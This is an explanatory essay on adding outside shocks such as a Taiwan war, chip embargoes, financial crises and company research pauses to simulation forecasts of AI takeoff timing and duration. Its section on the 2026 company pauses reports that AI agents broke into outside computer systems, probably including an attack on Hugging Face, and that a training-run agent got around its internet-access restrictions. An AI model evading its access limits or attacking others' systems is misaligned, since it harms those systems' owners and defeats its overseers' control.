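# How delaying shocks change forecasts of when AI takeoff arrives and how long it lasts

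## What a takeoff simulation produces and what a shock does to it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from doing part of the work of AI research to far surpassing the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since there is no past takeoff to study, some forecasters estimate when it will begin and how long it will last by building quantitative models and simulating many possible futures. Most of these models assume that nothing interrupts research. Wars, cuts in chip supply, financial crises and government-imposed pauses would all interrupt it, and a forecast that leaves them out may put its dates too early or misjudge how long takeoff lasts.

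### Compute, research and the feedback between them

Compute is the calculation that chips do, usually counted in arithmetic operations. AI developers use it to train models, run them, and test new research ideas in experiments. More training compute generally gives a more capable model, while better algorithms give the same capability with less compute. Modellers combine both into one quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its training compute and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability, its effective compute rises sixfold.

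The feedback comes from AI systems that help with AI research. Better systems speed up the research, which then produces even better systems sooner. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to forecast when this process will reach its main milestones. The model divides the process into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding work. The same group later restated this definition as a test of whether the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Takeoff, as used below, starts at this milestone.

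But coding is only part of research. Someone still has to choose the directions, pick the experiments and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. The middle stage runs until AI also matches the best human researcher in taste and can then do all AI research without people. In the model, such a system is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

In the last stage, AI improves itself, and the model also tracks AI's general ability. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional. The group describes its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough, so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less well supported than its dates for the Automated Coder.

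The speed of the last stage depends on whether each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. New ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort, but the AI's research taste also improves, so each experiment yields more. If taste improves quickly enough, the doublings speed up even with no extra compute, and takeoff can be over within months. Otherwise, progress slows until more compute arrives. Further gains in coding help less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. In the group's simulations, some runs go from SAR to ASI in months and others stall.

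### From one run to a distribution

A simple calculation shows how a model turns assumptions into a date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the extra speed, uplift minus 1, and assume it doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

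The Automated Coder's arrival date depends on the starting uplift and the doubling time. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it considers biased downward. If the starting uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the extra speed must grow 95-fold, and the Automated Coder slips to May 2029. If the starting uplift is 2 but the doubling time is 3.5 months, the Automated Coder comes forward to November 2027. That doubling time is roughly what staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic imply after a correction.

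Nobody knows which parameter values are right, so a Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times with different ones. The modeller first writes down a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter. In each run, or rollout, a computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the equations forward, and records the date of every milestone. Each run represents one possible future, and the dates from many runs form a distribution.

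The full AI Futures Model works the same way but has many more components. Its uplift trend accelerates as full automation approaches, and the growth of effective compute depends on AI's help with research and on the supply of compute and human labour. The model also estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by three separate methods, which extrapolate coding uplift, company revenue and the length of coding task that AI can complete, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The spread of the results therefore largely reflects the forecasters' uncertainty.

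Forecasters usually summarize the distribution by its 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles, the dates by which 10%, 50% and 90% of the runs have reached the milestone. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model, put these dates at 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085 for the Automated Coder. People sometimes misread them as dates for general or superhuman AI. The *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2030, and in August Lifland and colleagues published new percentiles.

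| Forecast for the Automated Coder | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |

A cumulative probability is the share of simulation runs in which a milestone has arrived by a given date. With Brendan Halstead's parameters, the model gave about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, he found this too confident and lowered the two figures to 60% and 80%.

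The table also shows a long right tail. In Lifland's August forecast, the median is two and a half years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile is almost 41 years after the median. This is partly because, as the AI Futures Project explained in reply to a reader's question, compute and human labour grow more slowly the further one projects. A run that doesn't reach the Automated Coder during the present build-up therefore progresses towards it more slowly afterwards. The mean of such dates is a poor summary, since a handful of runs that reach the milestone in the next century can shift it by years while barely changing the median.

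All these percentiles include judgement added after the simulation. In December Lifland's own parameters gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, and he pushed both later by hand, mainly to allow for errors in the model and for shortages of training data that it leaves out. Adding shocks to such a forecast requires individual runs, not just three adjusted percentiles. One way to get them is Halstead's procedure, in which he gave some simulated runs more weight and others less until together they matched his adjusted distribution. He also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff length of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that the model might have missed. A shock can be added to a simulation in much the same way, as a random change to an individual run.

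The August dates already look late. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They calculated that AI's own contribution was a 1.7-times speed-up, which had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive August distribution. When they kept only the runs that matched this speed-up, the median for SAR was February 2027, though also requiring runs to match a slower pace in May 2026 moved the predictions later again. They all now expect SAR in 2027 and put 35–65% on TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An AI that makes every human researcher obsolete can also do the coding, so the Automated Coder should arrive no later than SAR, and the August medians of Lifland and Halstead no longer fit their view. Their August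 percentiles are out of date, but they remain useful as a fully specified example of a skewed forecast.

### Arrival date and takeoff duration

"Slow AI progress" can mean that takeoff starts late or that it lasts a long time, and a simulation can produce either without the other. The arrival date is the calendar date on which a run first reaches a named milestone. Takeoff duration is the calendar time between two milestones, including any interruptions. Here it is measured from the Automated Coder to ASI unless another endpoint is named.

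In one invented run, A, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029 and ASI in January 2033. In another, B, the Automated Coder arrives in January 2031 and ASI in January 2032. Run B's takeoff starts two years later but lasts one year instead of four, so it reaches ASI a year earlier. Comparing only the Automated Coder dates would make run B look slower.

The modeller has to measure the duration of takeoff within each run and then look at the distribution of those durations, because subtracting one median date from another can give the wrong answer. Suppose three runs reach the Automated Coder in 2028, 2030 and 2032, and ASI in 2036, 2031 and 2034 respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2034, four years apart, but the durations are eight years, one year and two years, with a median of two. Measuring duration within each run is how Lifland could put a 30% chance on a takeoff of under a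 year in December 2025 while his median for its start was still more than six years away.

### Adding shocks

Besides parameter uncertainty, luck in the research process also makes takeoff dates vary, and it would do so even if every parameter were known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which improvements arrive at random moments, each multiplies capability, and higher capability brings the next one sooner on average. In the paper's main illustration, every improvement doubles capability. The first takes 4.5 months on average and each later one about 0.76 times as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite after an expected 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19.0 months. This infinity is a limit of the idealised model, not a prediction about real systems. Through chance alone, 5% of runs reach that point within 9.7 months and 5% take more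 than 31.9. The paper does not offer these numbers as empirical forecasts. Every improvement in its model is positive, and it does not claim that its results hold under negative shocks. Any effect of outside events on the dates would be in addition to this spread.

A shock is a discrete outside event that changes the inputs to AI progress. An embargo on chips reduces compute, while mobilising researchers for a war may reduce labour, or increase it if the war effort includes AI. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Model has explicitly simulated the leading AI system's training run, because a software improvement takes effect only when someone trains a model that uses it. The AI Futures Project notes that this also makes it possible to predict the effects of policies that restrict compute.

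The delay is the extra calendar time that a shock adds before a milestone, and it need not equal the length of the shock. Two years of research at half speed cost roughly one year. The simplest case is a complete halt after which research resumes exactly where it stopped. Here is run A again, with a halt of one year placed before or after the Automated Coder:

| Run A | Automated Coder | ASI | Takeoff duration | Active research time |
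|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | January 2029 | January 2033 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Halt during 2028 | January 2030 | January 2034 | 4 years | 4 years |
| Halt during 2030 | January 2029 | January 2034 | 5 years | 4 years |

Active research time is the takeoff duration minus the time research was halted. Both halts delay ASI by a year, but only the 2030 halt lengthens takeoff. The 2028 halt delays the whole takeoff without changing its duration, at least if nothing useful, such as a stock of new chips, builds up during the wait.

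How often runs suffer a shock depends on the shock rate λ, the chance per year that a shock begins. Assume that λ is constant and that shocks begin independently of one another. Cut a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of a shock in any one slice is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without a shock is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink this approaches e^(−λt), and therefore

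P(at least one shock in t years) = 1 − e^(−λt).

With λ = 0.05, which means one shock every twenty years on average, the chance of at least one shock is 4.9% over one year and 39% over ten. The ten-year figure is below 50% because some decades contain two or more shocks, which leaves more decades with none. If different kinds of shock are independent, their rates add, so wars at 0.02 a year and imposed pauses at 0.03 give a combined rate of 0.05. Real wars and crises tend to cluster, and a race towards powerful AI might make them more likely, so the constant rate is a starting point that a modeller may have good reason to abandon.

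Even so, the formula shows that in a skewed forecast, shocks are most likely to hit the runs that were already going to arrive late. If λ is again 0.05 and time is counted from August 2026, a run that reaches the Automated Coder at Lifland's 10th percentile, in June 2027, has a 4% chance of meeting a shock first. The chance is 16% at his median, in January 2030, and 89% at his 90th percentile, in October 2070. The November update forecasts SAR by the end of 2027. At the same rate, the chance of a shock between the update and that date is just under 6%.

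## Checking which shocks the baseline forecast already includes

A published forecast may already include delays from wars, crises or pauses, and a modeller who adds them again counts them twice. Suppose a forecaster expects the Automated Coder in 2030 if nothing goes wrong, but sees a 20% chance of a war that would delay it by five years. The risk of war adds one year on average, so she publishes a mean arrival date of 2031. If a modeller mistakes 2031 for the date without a war and simulates the same 20% chance of war, the mean moves to 2032. One year of the two-year delay is an error, and the modeller can't detect it from the simulation's output.

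To avoid this, the modeller has to find out what the baseline assumes about interruptions before adding any. Published baselines are conditional forecasts, extrapolated trends or unconditional judgments, and which shocks can still be added depends on the type.

### Three kinds of baseline

A conditional forecast that assumes nothing interrupts progress includes no delay from shocks, so the modeller can add the delay from all of them. A forecast that assumes only that governments won't pause AI development leaves out delay from pauses but may already include delay from wars.

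An extrapolated trend extends a line fitted to past data, and disruptions in those years have already made that line less steep. If halts took up one year of a ten-year series, progress averaged 90% of its undisrupted speed, so a milestone that needs nine years of uninterrupted research looks ten years away. Adding halts at the same frequency would push the forecast to 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11.1 years, double counting 1.1 years of delay. The modeller should add only shocks larger than those in the fitted years.

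Another option is to take the old halts out of the trend, which brings the milestone back to nine years, and then simulate every shock, large or small. This is harder because it requires estimating how much the old disruptions slowed progress. But it gives a more realistic spread of dates, because separately simulated halts would hit some runs twice and miss others, whereas leaving them in the trend slows every run by the same 10%.

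An unconditional judgment is a forecast of when the milestone will arrive in the actual world, whatever happens on the way. Normally no delay for shocks should be added to it, unless the forecaster accidentally ignored them. In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), an AI safety podcast, Eli Lifland explained how this can happen when someone writes a scenario by choosing the most likely event at each point. If an extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen. Over three years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%, yet the scenario contains none. Lifland thought that AI 2027, the scenario of rapid AI progress that he and his colleagues published in April 2025, probably had too few extreme events for this reason. A forecaster who imagines the most likely future and takes a date from it can make the same mistake while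 believing that the date already accounts for shocks.

A single forecast can also include one shock and leave out another, so the modeller has to check each shock separately. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how long AI that could do most work would take to spread through the economy. Regulation accounts for much of the probability it gives to a gap of more than three years. Adding a regulatory delay to that forecast would therefore count regulation twice, but adding a delay caused by war might not double-count anything.

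### What the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a good test case because the group has changed what they are conditional on. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) described its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include manual adjustments, as forecasts of what will happen in the world. Taken literally, this means Lifland's December 2025 percentiles are unconditional, so a modeller should not add any delay for shocks to them.

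But in August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasters were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. Lifland's main reasons for his December adjustments, model error and data shortages, also suggest that any allowance for shocks was small, since neither is an outside event. However, he didn't say in his announcement how much of the 23 years he added to the 90th percentile came from each cause.

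We therefore can't say with confidence whether the December forecast already includes the shocks. A modeller can run the simulation twice, once adding every shock and once adding none, and treat the two results as bounds. The allowance for shocks implied in the supplement is a reason to move somewhat towards the result with none added, but the group says it gave the matter little thought, which makes the result with every shock added more plausible.

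The August 2026 forecasts are easier to use. From then on, the group made its forecasts conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than accounting for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Its example of what the condition rules out is government intervention to slow AI down. It doesn't mention war, but the condition seems to exclude slowdowns from wars, embargoes and financial crises too, because the group was contrasting it with an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns. One could argue that if a war destroyed the chip factories, the slower progress that followed would still be the fastest technically feasible, but this reading seems strained. Wars, embargoes and financial crises can therefore all be added to the August percentiles.

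The group's November update is worded more narrowly and assumes only that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. That rules out a government pause but not a banking crisis, so the November wording alone doesn't settle whether the forecasters had already allowed for a crisis. Since the August policy was meant to apply to later forecasts too, the simplest interpretation is that they hadn't allowed for one.

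The condition can leave out a very long delay. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the scenario isn't evidence that such a delay is likely. But the group thinks the delay is plausible enough to aim for. If the delay happened, a correct forecast of when superintelligence becomes technically feasible would give a date ten years before superintelligence arrived.

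Even with a conditional baseline, the modeller has to check for slowdowns already in the equations. For example, the AI Futures Model already slows the growth of compute and labour in later years, so adding a gradual loss of investor interest could count part of that slowdown twice. The modeller should treat a financial crash as a fall below the path the model already assumes.

Hand adjustments to takeoff duration raise a similar problem. In August Brendan Halstead limited the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in each simulated run to two years, five years, ten years or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for AI speeding up the design and production of chips. The limit assumes no interruptions, so if a run has a two-year limit and research halts for one year during takeoff, takeoff should be able to last three years. The modeller has to apply the limit before adding the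 halt, because applying it afterwards would remove the delay.

### Whether forecasters should state what they leave out

Readers have complained that they can't tell which shocks a forecast includes. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, could plausibly begin before takeoff and for reasons unrelated to AI. The post says that most AI forecasts treat any such conflict as a consequence of the AI race, and that the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts didn't mention a conflict at all. The group had certainly considered one. In the tabletop exercises described on the AI 2027 website, players act out the development of advanced AI, and Taiwan is sometimes invaded. But including an invasion in an exercise doesn't mean the simulated dates account for it.

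The post accepts that it is reasonable to build a model without outside shocks, but says forecasters should state this clearly and ideally estimate how likely the missing events are if the chance is significant. This seems right. A conditional forecast is more useful to a modeller than an unconditional one, since experts on AI research can forecast the research and leave wars to people who know about them. But this division of labour works only if each group knows what the other has left out.

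Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments to a different part of the post. He thought it was misleading to say that his group now expected takeoff in the 2030s. The author changed the post to say that only some of the forecasters had median dates for superintelligence in that decade. Another commenter replied that the correction hardly affected the argument. By that commenter's reading, Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave no more than about a 25% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2028, leaving plenty of time for a war to come first.

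The post had asked for both the condition and the probability that it would fail, but the August clarification gave only the condition. Readers can add shocks to the forecast knowing only the condition, but they also need the probability to estimate when the Automated Coder will actually arrive. The group later moved its forecast towards 2027, which makes the omission less serious for its central dates because there is less time for a shock to occur. The omission is no less serious for the late dates in the right tail.

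### Questions about the world as it will be

Forecasting platforms and expert surveys usually ask when something will happen, without telling people to assume that nothing interferes. Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. A war could delay that date, so forecasters ought to have included the chance of one already. A government that built such a system in secret during a war would delay the announcement without delaying the AI, so a modeller forecasting when the capability arrives would have to treat the two dates separately.

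In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for the report *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050.

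The second answer assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, not that progress is undisrupted. A war that delayed AGI from 2040 to 2060 would make the expected date later. A permanent ban would reduce the 80% chance but leave the conditional date unchanged, because that date excludes futures with a ban. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so their overall median would be later than 2050. A modeller who treated 2050 as a date without shocks and then added wars would count wars twice. Adding permanent bans would also be a mistake, because the experts' other 20% already allows for them.

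The question's wording specifies which futures the experts should include, but they may not have thought much about war or regulation. Only their written reasons can show whether they did. If they mention only algorithms and compute, the modeller has some grounds for adding shocks, though it would be wise to report the result without them as well.

Personal forecasts often need even closer reading because a condition may appear in only one sentence. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, without conditions. He then says he would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nothing is done to slow down. He later adds that collective action by laboratories or governments would make these timelines longer, which suggests that both forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns.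 A modeller could add a government pause to either forecast, but would have to guess whether Mowshowitz had already allowed for a war.

### What a fitted trend already contains

For a trend, the test is which disruptions occurred while the data were being collected. Here are three trends that forecasters use, with the disruptions that fall inside each period:

| Trend | Period covered | Disruptions inside it |
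|---|---|---|
| METR's measurements of the length of coding task AI can complete, full series | Models released since 2019 | The pandemic and the chip shortage of 2020–2022 |
| Epoch AI's capability index, recent part | Since 2024 | Some of the laboratories' pauses of 2026 |
| Anthropic's staff surveys of coding uplift | September 2025 to April 2026 | None of these |

METR's full series covers two worldwide disruptions, the pandemic and the chip shortage, so its slope already reflects any slowdown they caused in AI progress. The size of that slowdown is hard to estimate. Progress on METR's tasks has been faster since 2024 than before, and the disruptions may have held it back in the earlier years. But at about the time progress sped up, AI companies also began to use far more reinforcement learning, training in which a model is rewarded for successful actions, and the trend alone doesn't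 show how much each explains.

Anthropic's surveys have the opposite problem. The AI Futures Project gives coding uplift more weight than its other two methods, and it bases its growth rate partly on staff estimates rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Those estimates come from two surveys about different models, and the first is a median from 30 heavy users while the second is a geometric mean. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't show whether anything slowed progress between them. Almost any shock can be added to this trend without double counting, but the trend itself is weakly supported.

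One way to look for an effect of the 2026 pauses is to check Epoch AI's index, which combines results on many tests into one capability score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. The index still stayed on its trend. Epoch AI's September 2026 data show growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

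This is very weak evidence that pauses don't matter. At 15 points a year, the rate the AI Futures Project used in August, two weeks of lost progress come to 15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points. Epoch AI's own tables differ by 0.4 points on the score of OpenAI's older o1 model, and new models often raise the best score by several points at once. If scores typically fall within two points of the line, a complete halt would have to last about seven weeks to match that scatter. The index also covers only released and tested models. A pause in September affects models that come out months later, and even then a competitor's progress can hide the effect.

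A quiet period also doesn't show that large shocks are rare. With a shock rate of 0.05 a year, 90% of two-year periods would contain no shock. Even at 0.2 a year, 67% would contain none. A forecaster can therefore add the full delay from a major war, an embargo or a year-long pause to a trend fitted to data since 2024. It matters little whether the trend already includes a two-week pause, because counting that pause twice would add at most about two weeks.

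## Choosing how often shocks come and how long they last

For each shock missing from the baseline, the modeller has to choose a shock rate and a delay, both of which are very uncertain. For a war over Taiwan, published figures support a rate of about 1% to 10% a year and a disruption of two months to fifteen years. Most other shocks have only a few historical cases, or none.

### From a published probability to a yearly rate

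Forecasters usually give the chance p that something happens within t years, whereas a simulation needs a yearly rate. If the rate is constant, p = 1 − e^(−λt), and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(1 − p) / t.

A 37% chance over four years therefore corresponds to a rate of −ln(0.63)/4 ≈ 0.116, or 11.6% a year. Dividing 37% by four gives 9.3%, which is too low. A first invasion can happen in the fourth year only if the first three passed without one, so the rate has to be higher to reach 37% in total.

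Some events never affect AI. For example, China could seize a small Taiwanese island while the chip factories on the main island kept running. The modeller should therefore multiply the annual rate by the chance that an event disrupts AI's inputs. If that chance is 50%, the rate falls from 11.6% to 5.8% a year. Halving the 37% before converting it to an annual rate gives 5.1%, because that method assumes that a harmless crisis rules out a later, harmful one. In Taiwan's case, the risk of a harmful crisis would surely remain, so it is better to convert first.

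### How likely a war over Taiwan is

Taiwan matters to AI mainly because of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design. According to a report by Yadav and Reason for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, TSMC has over 50% of this business worldwide and close to 90% for the most advanced chips.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites prices from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The prices implied about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Converting these chances to annual rates requires the post's date. It seems to date from the first months of 2026, because it treats the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model as new and gives Xi Jinping's age as 72. The rates are 12.4% and 11.6% a year if counted from January 2026, or 14.2% and 12.3% if counted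 from April.

The two prices imply a 78% chance of no invasion by the end of 2027 and a 63% chance of none before 2030. The implied invasion rate for 2028 and 2029 is therefore −ln(0.63/0.78)/2 ≈ 10.7% a year, which doesn't depend on the post's date.

The post, whose writer claims no expertise on China, calls 22% maybe a bit high and the other prices about right. Traders using play money also have little reason to correct a price that won't pay out for years. The prices also go out of date. At a constant rate of 11.6% a year, someone starting a simulation in January 2027 should use an 11% chance of invasion by the end of that year, not 22%, though the current price would be better still.

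Other forecasts are lower. *The Latent Military Realities of the Coming Taiwan Crisis* reports older Metaculus forecasts of 20–50% for some kind of Chinese military intervention by 2035, or 2.2% to 6.9% a year over roughly ten years. These forecasts should be higher than Manifold's 37% for an invasion by 2030, because they cover more kinds of intervention and a longer period. The 20% forecast and Manifold's price therefore can't both be right. The same essay considers a blockade significantly more likely than an invasion, and according to the Taiwan post, the Manifold prices probably don't cover blockades at all. The invasion price may therefore understate how often some Taiwan crisis would interrupt chip supply.

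Silicon UK's *US Warns Of Economic Damage If China Invades Taiwan* reports that Avril Haines, then the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that an invasion could halt TSMC's production. The Taiwan post predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip manufacturing in a shooting war. Yadav and Reason doubt that Taiwan would demolish its own factories, partly because the threat would do little to deter China, but they find sabotage of key equipment more credible. They also point out that the most advanced machines need constant maintenance and might not work for even a day unattended. Production could therefore stop even if neither side destroyed the factories.

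A 90% chance that an invasion reaches AI's inputs seems reasonable. A blockade or the seizure of an island is less certain to do so, since it might end in a settlement that keeps the factories open. The percentages in the third column of this table are guesses on that basis:

| Case | Rate of the event | Chance it reaches AI inputs | Resulting shock rate | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
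|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Metaculus, 20% by 2035 | 2.2% | 50% | 1.1% | 3% | 10% |
| Middle: Metaculus, 50% by 2035 | 6.9% | 70% | 4.9% | 14% | 38% |
| High: Manifold, 37% before 2030 | 11.6% | 90% | 10.4% | 27% | 65% |

The high case covers only invasions, so adding blockades would raise it further. The middle case is a sensible default, but a modeller should draw a new rate for each simulation rather than use the middle case in all of them. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. The average rate, 5.5%, gives a 42% chance of a shock within ten years, but the correct figure is 36%, the average of the chances at the two rates. Drawing a new rate for each run gives the correct figure and also includes the uncertainty about the rate in the results.

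### How long a Taiwan war would delay AI

The Taiwan post cites two estimates of how long a disruption to chip supply would last. One is 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC, and the other is about 15 years of very low chip production.

The post takes the 20 months from a linked report that it doesn't name, and it doesn't explain whether catching up means making equally advanced chips or making as many of them, which are very different tasks. By one measure of technology, TSMC's rivals have already caught up. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had devices with "2-nanometre" chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first wasn't due until the third. Such labels are partly marketing, as Yadav and Reason explain, so matching labels don't prove that the chips are equally good.

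Matching TSMC's volume would take longer. TechInsights describes a shortage of capacity for the most advanced chips, so rivals have few idle factories to offer TSMC's customers. A new factory can cost more than $20 billion and take three to five years to start operating, according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. That assumes the workers, materials and equipment are available, and after a war several countries would be competing for all three. Twenty months therefore looks too short to replace Taiwan's output, though it could be about right for a rival that only had to improve its technology.

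The 15-year estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* (August 2022), a newsletter and podcast episode with guests including Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association. It predicts that without Taiwan, world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. ChinaTalk gives no calculation to support this judgement. The estimate also covers chips of every kind, and the supply for AI would probably recover sooner than the total because AI companies and governments could outbid car and phone makers for the remaining chips.

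The United States still depends heavily on Taiwan for chips, although a commenter on the Taiwan post argued that the estimate is out of date because this dependence has since fallen and TSMC's Arizona factory is already operating. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, counts more than $450 billion of private investment prompted by the US CHIPS Act but says the new efforts are several years behind Taiwan's technology. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States to rely on Taiwan for decades, partly because TSMC does not intend to move its research or most advanced manufacturing abroad.

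Both estimates are of how long the disruption would last, not how much it would delay the milestone. Data centres would keep the chips they already had, so research would continue during the disruption. If no new chips arrive for three years and supply then resumes its old growth from where it stopped, every later level of compute comes three years late. But researchers will have had three extra years to improve the software, so the milestone slips by less than three years. The delay is no longer than the disruption unless supply never fully recovers.

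The cost of training on older chips gives a rough check. Yadav and Reason suggest that using them to train a leading model might multiply the cost by up to 10 or 20. If the compute a company can afford normally triples every year, a tenfold cost increase sets it back by ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years, and a twentyfold increase by 2.7 years. This calculation assumes that companies could buy enough older chips, which is doubtful in wartime. It also relies on a comparison with TSMC's earlier 3- and 5-nanometre chips, and the gap may have grown since.

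For an invasion, a reasonable distribution has a median delay of three years, a 10th percentile of one year and a 90th percentile of nine. These figures fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. About a quarter of the delays are shorter than 20 months and about 3% are longer than 15 years, which makes the 20-month estimate optimistic and the 15-year estimate extreme. The few very long delays raise the mean to 4.3 years. The median is a judgement, though Haines's warning of up to $1 trillion a year in economic damage for the first few years also suggests a disruption lasting years.

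Blockades need a separate distribution because some might be brief. Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition* describes a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, in which TSMC's production stopped for only two months. The game's designers thought a short interruption was worth studying, but the game doesn't show how likely one is. A range of two months to two years would cover both a quick settlement and a long siege. The delay could even be negative if military research sped up AI more than the loss of chips slowed it. Traders in the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave such a war an 18% chance of shortening them.

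### The company pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are evidence about much shorter delays. They followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, but neither stopped all its research. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and according to *Path to Astra* it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

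OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the restrictions on its internet access. By 25 September the company had said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI set no end date, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

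The August pauses suggest a delay of between zero and a few weeks. The delay is probably near the lower end, because researchers could work on something else during a pause and a competitor could reach the milestone first. The September pause could have lasted much longer, since its end depended on solving a technical problem. A modeller should treat pauses with a fixed end date differently from pauses that last until developers meet a safety condition, and should give the second kind a distribution of durations with a long right tail.

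These events are weak evidence of the shock rate. Three pauses in about three months would be twelve a year, but all three followed one cluster of related incidents. Such incidents may also become more common as AI grows more capable, in which case no constant rate would fit. Short pauses are simpler to model as a slight reduction in research speed in every run. If companies pause for two weeks four times a year and each pause stops half of their research, they lose four weeks of research a year, or about 8%.

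### What economic disasters suggest about recovery

Evidence on longer shocks comes from economists' studies of how countries recover from wars and depressions. Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) measured the largest falls in national output. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013), by Nakamura, Steinsson, Barro and Ursúa, used more than a century of data from 24 countries to estimate the course of disasters and recoveries. It found that disasters unfold over several years and that countries later recover only about half of the fall in consumption.

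A modeller should therefore not assume that a major war or depression lasts one year and leaves no lasting damage. But the effect of a permanent loss on AI depends on how fast the lost input normally grows. If a shock permanently removes a share s of an input that grows by a factor g each year, the input reaches any given level later by

ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln g years.

If half of a 30% fall is never recovered, the permanent loss is s = 0.15. With that loss, an economy that grows 2% a year reaches each level of output 8.2 years late, while compute that triples every year reaches each level less than two months late. So when compute is growing quickly, how long growth stops matters much more than the permanent loss. In the late runs of a skewed forecast, compute grows more slowly. At 20% a year, the same loss adds 11 months to the delay from the interruption itself.

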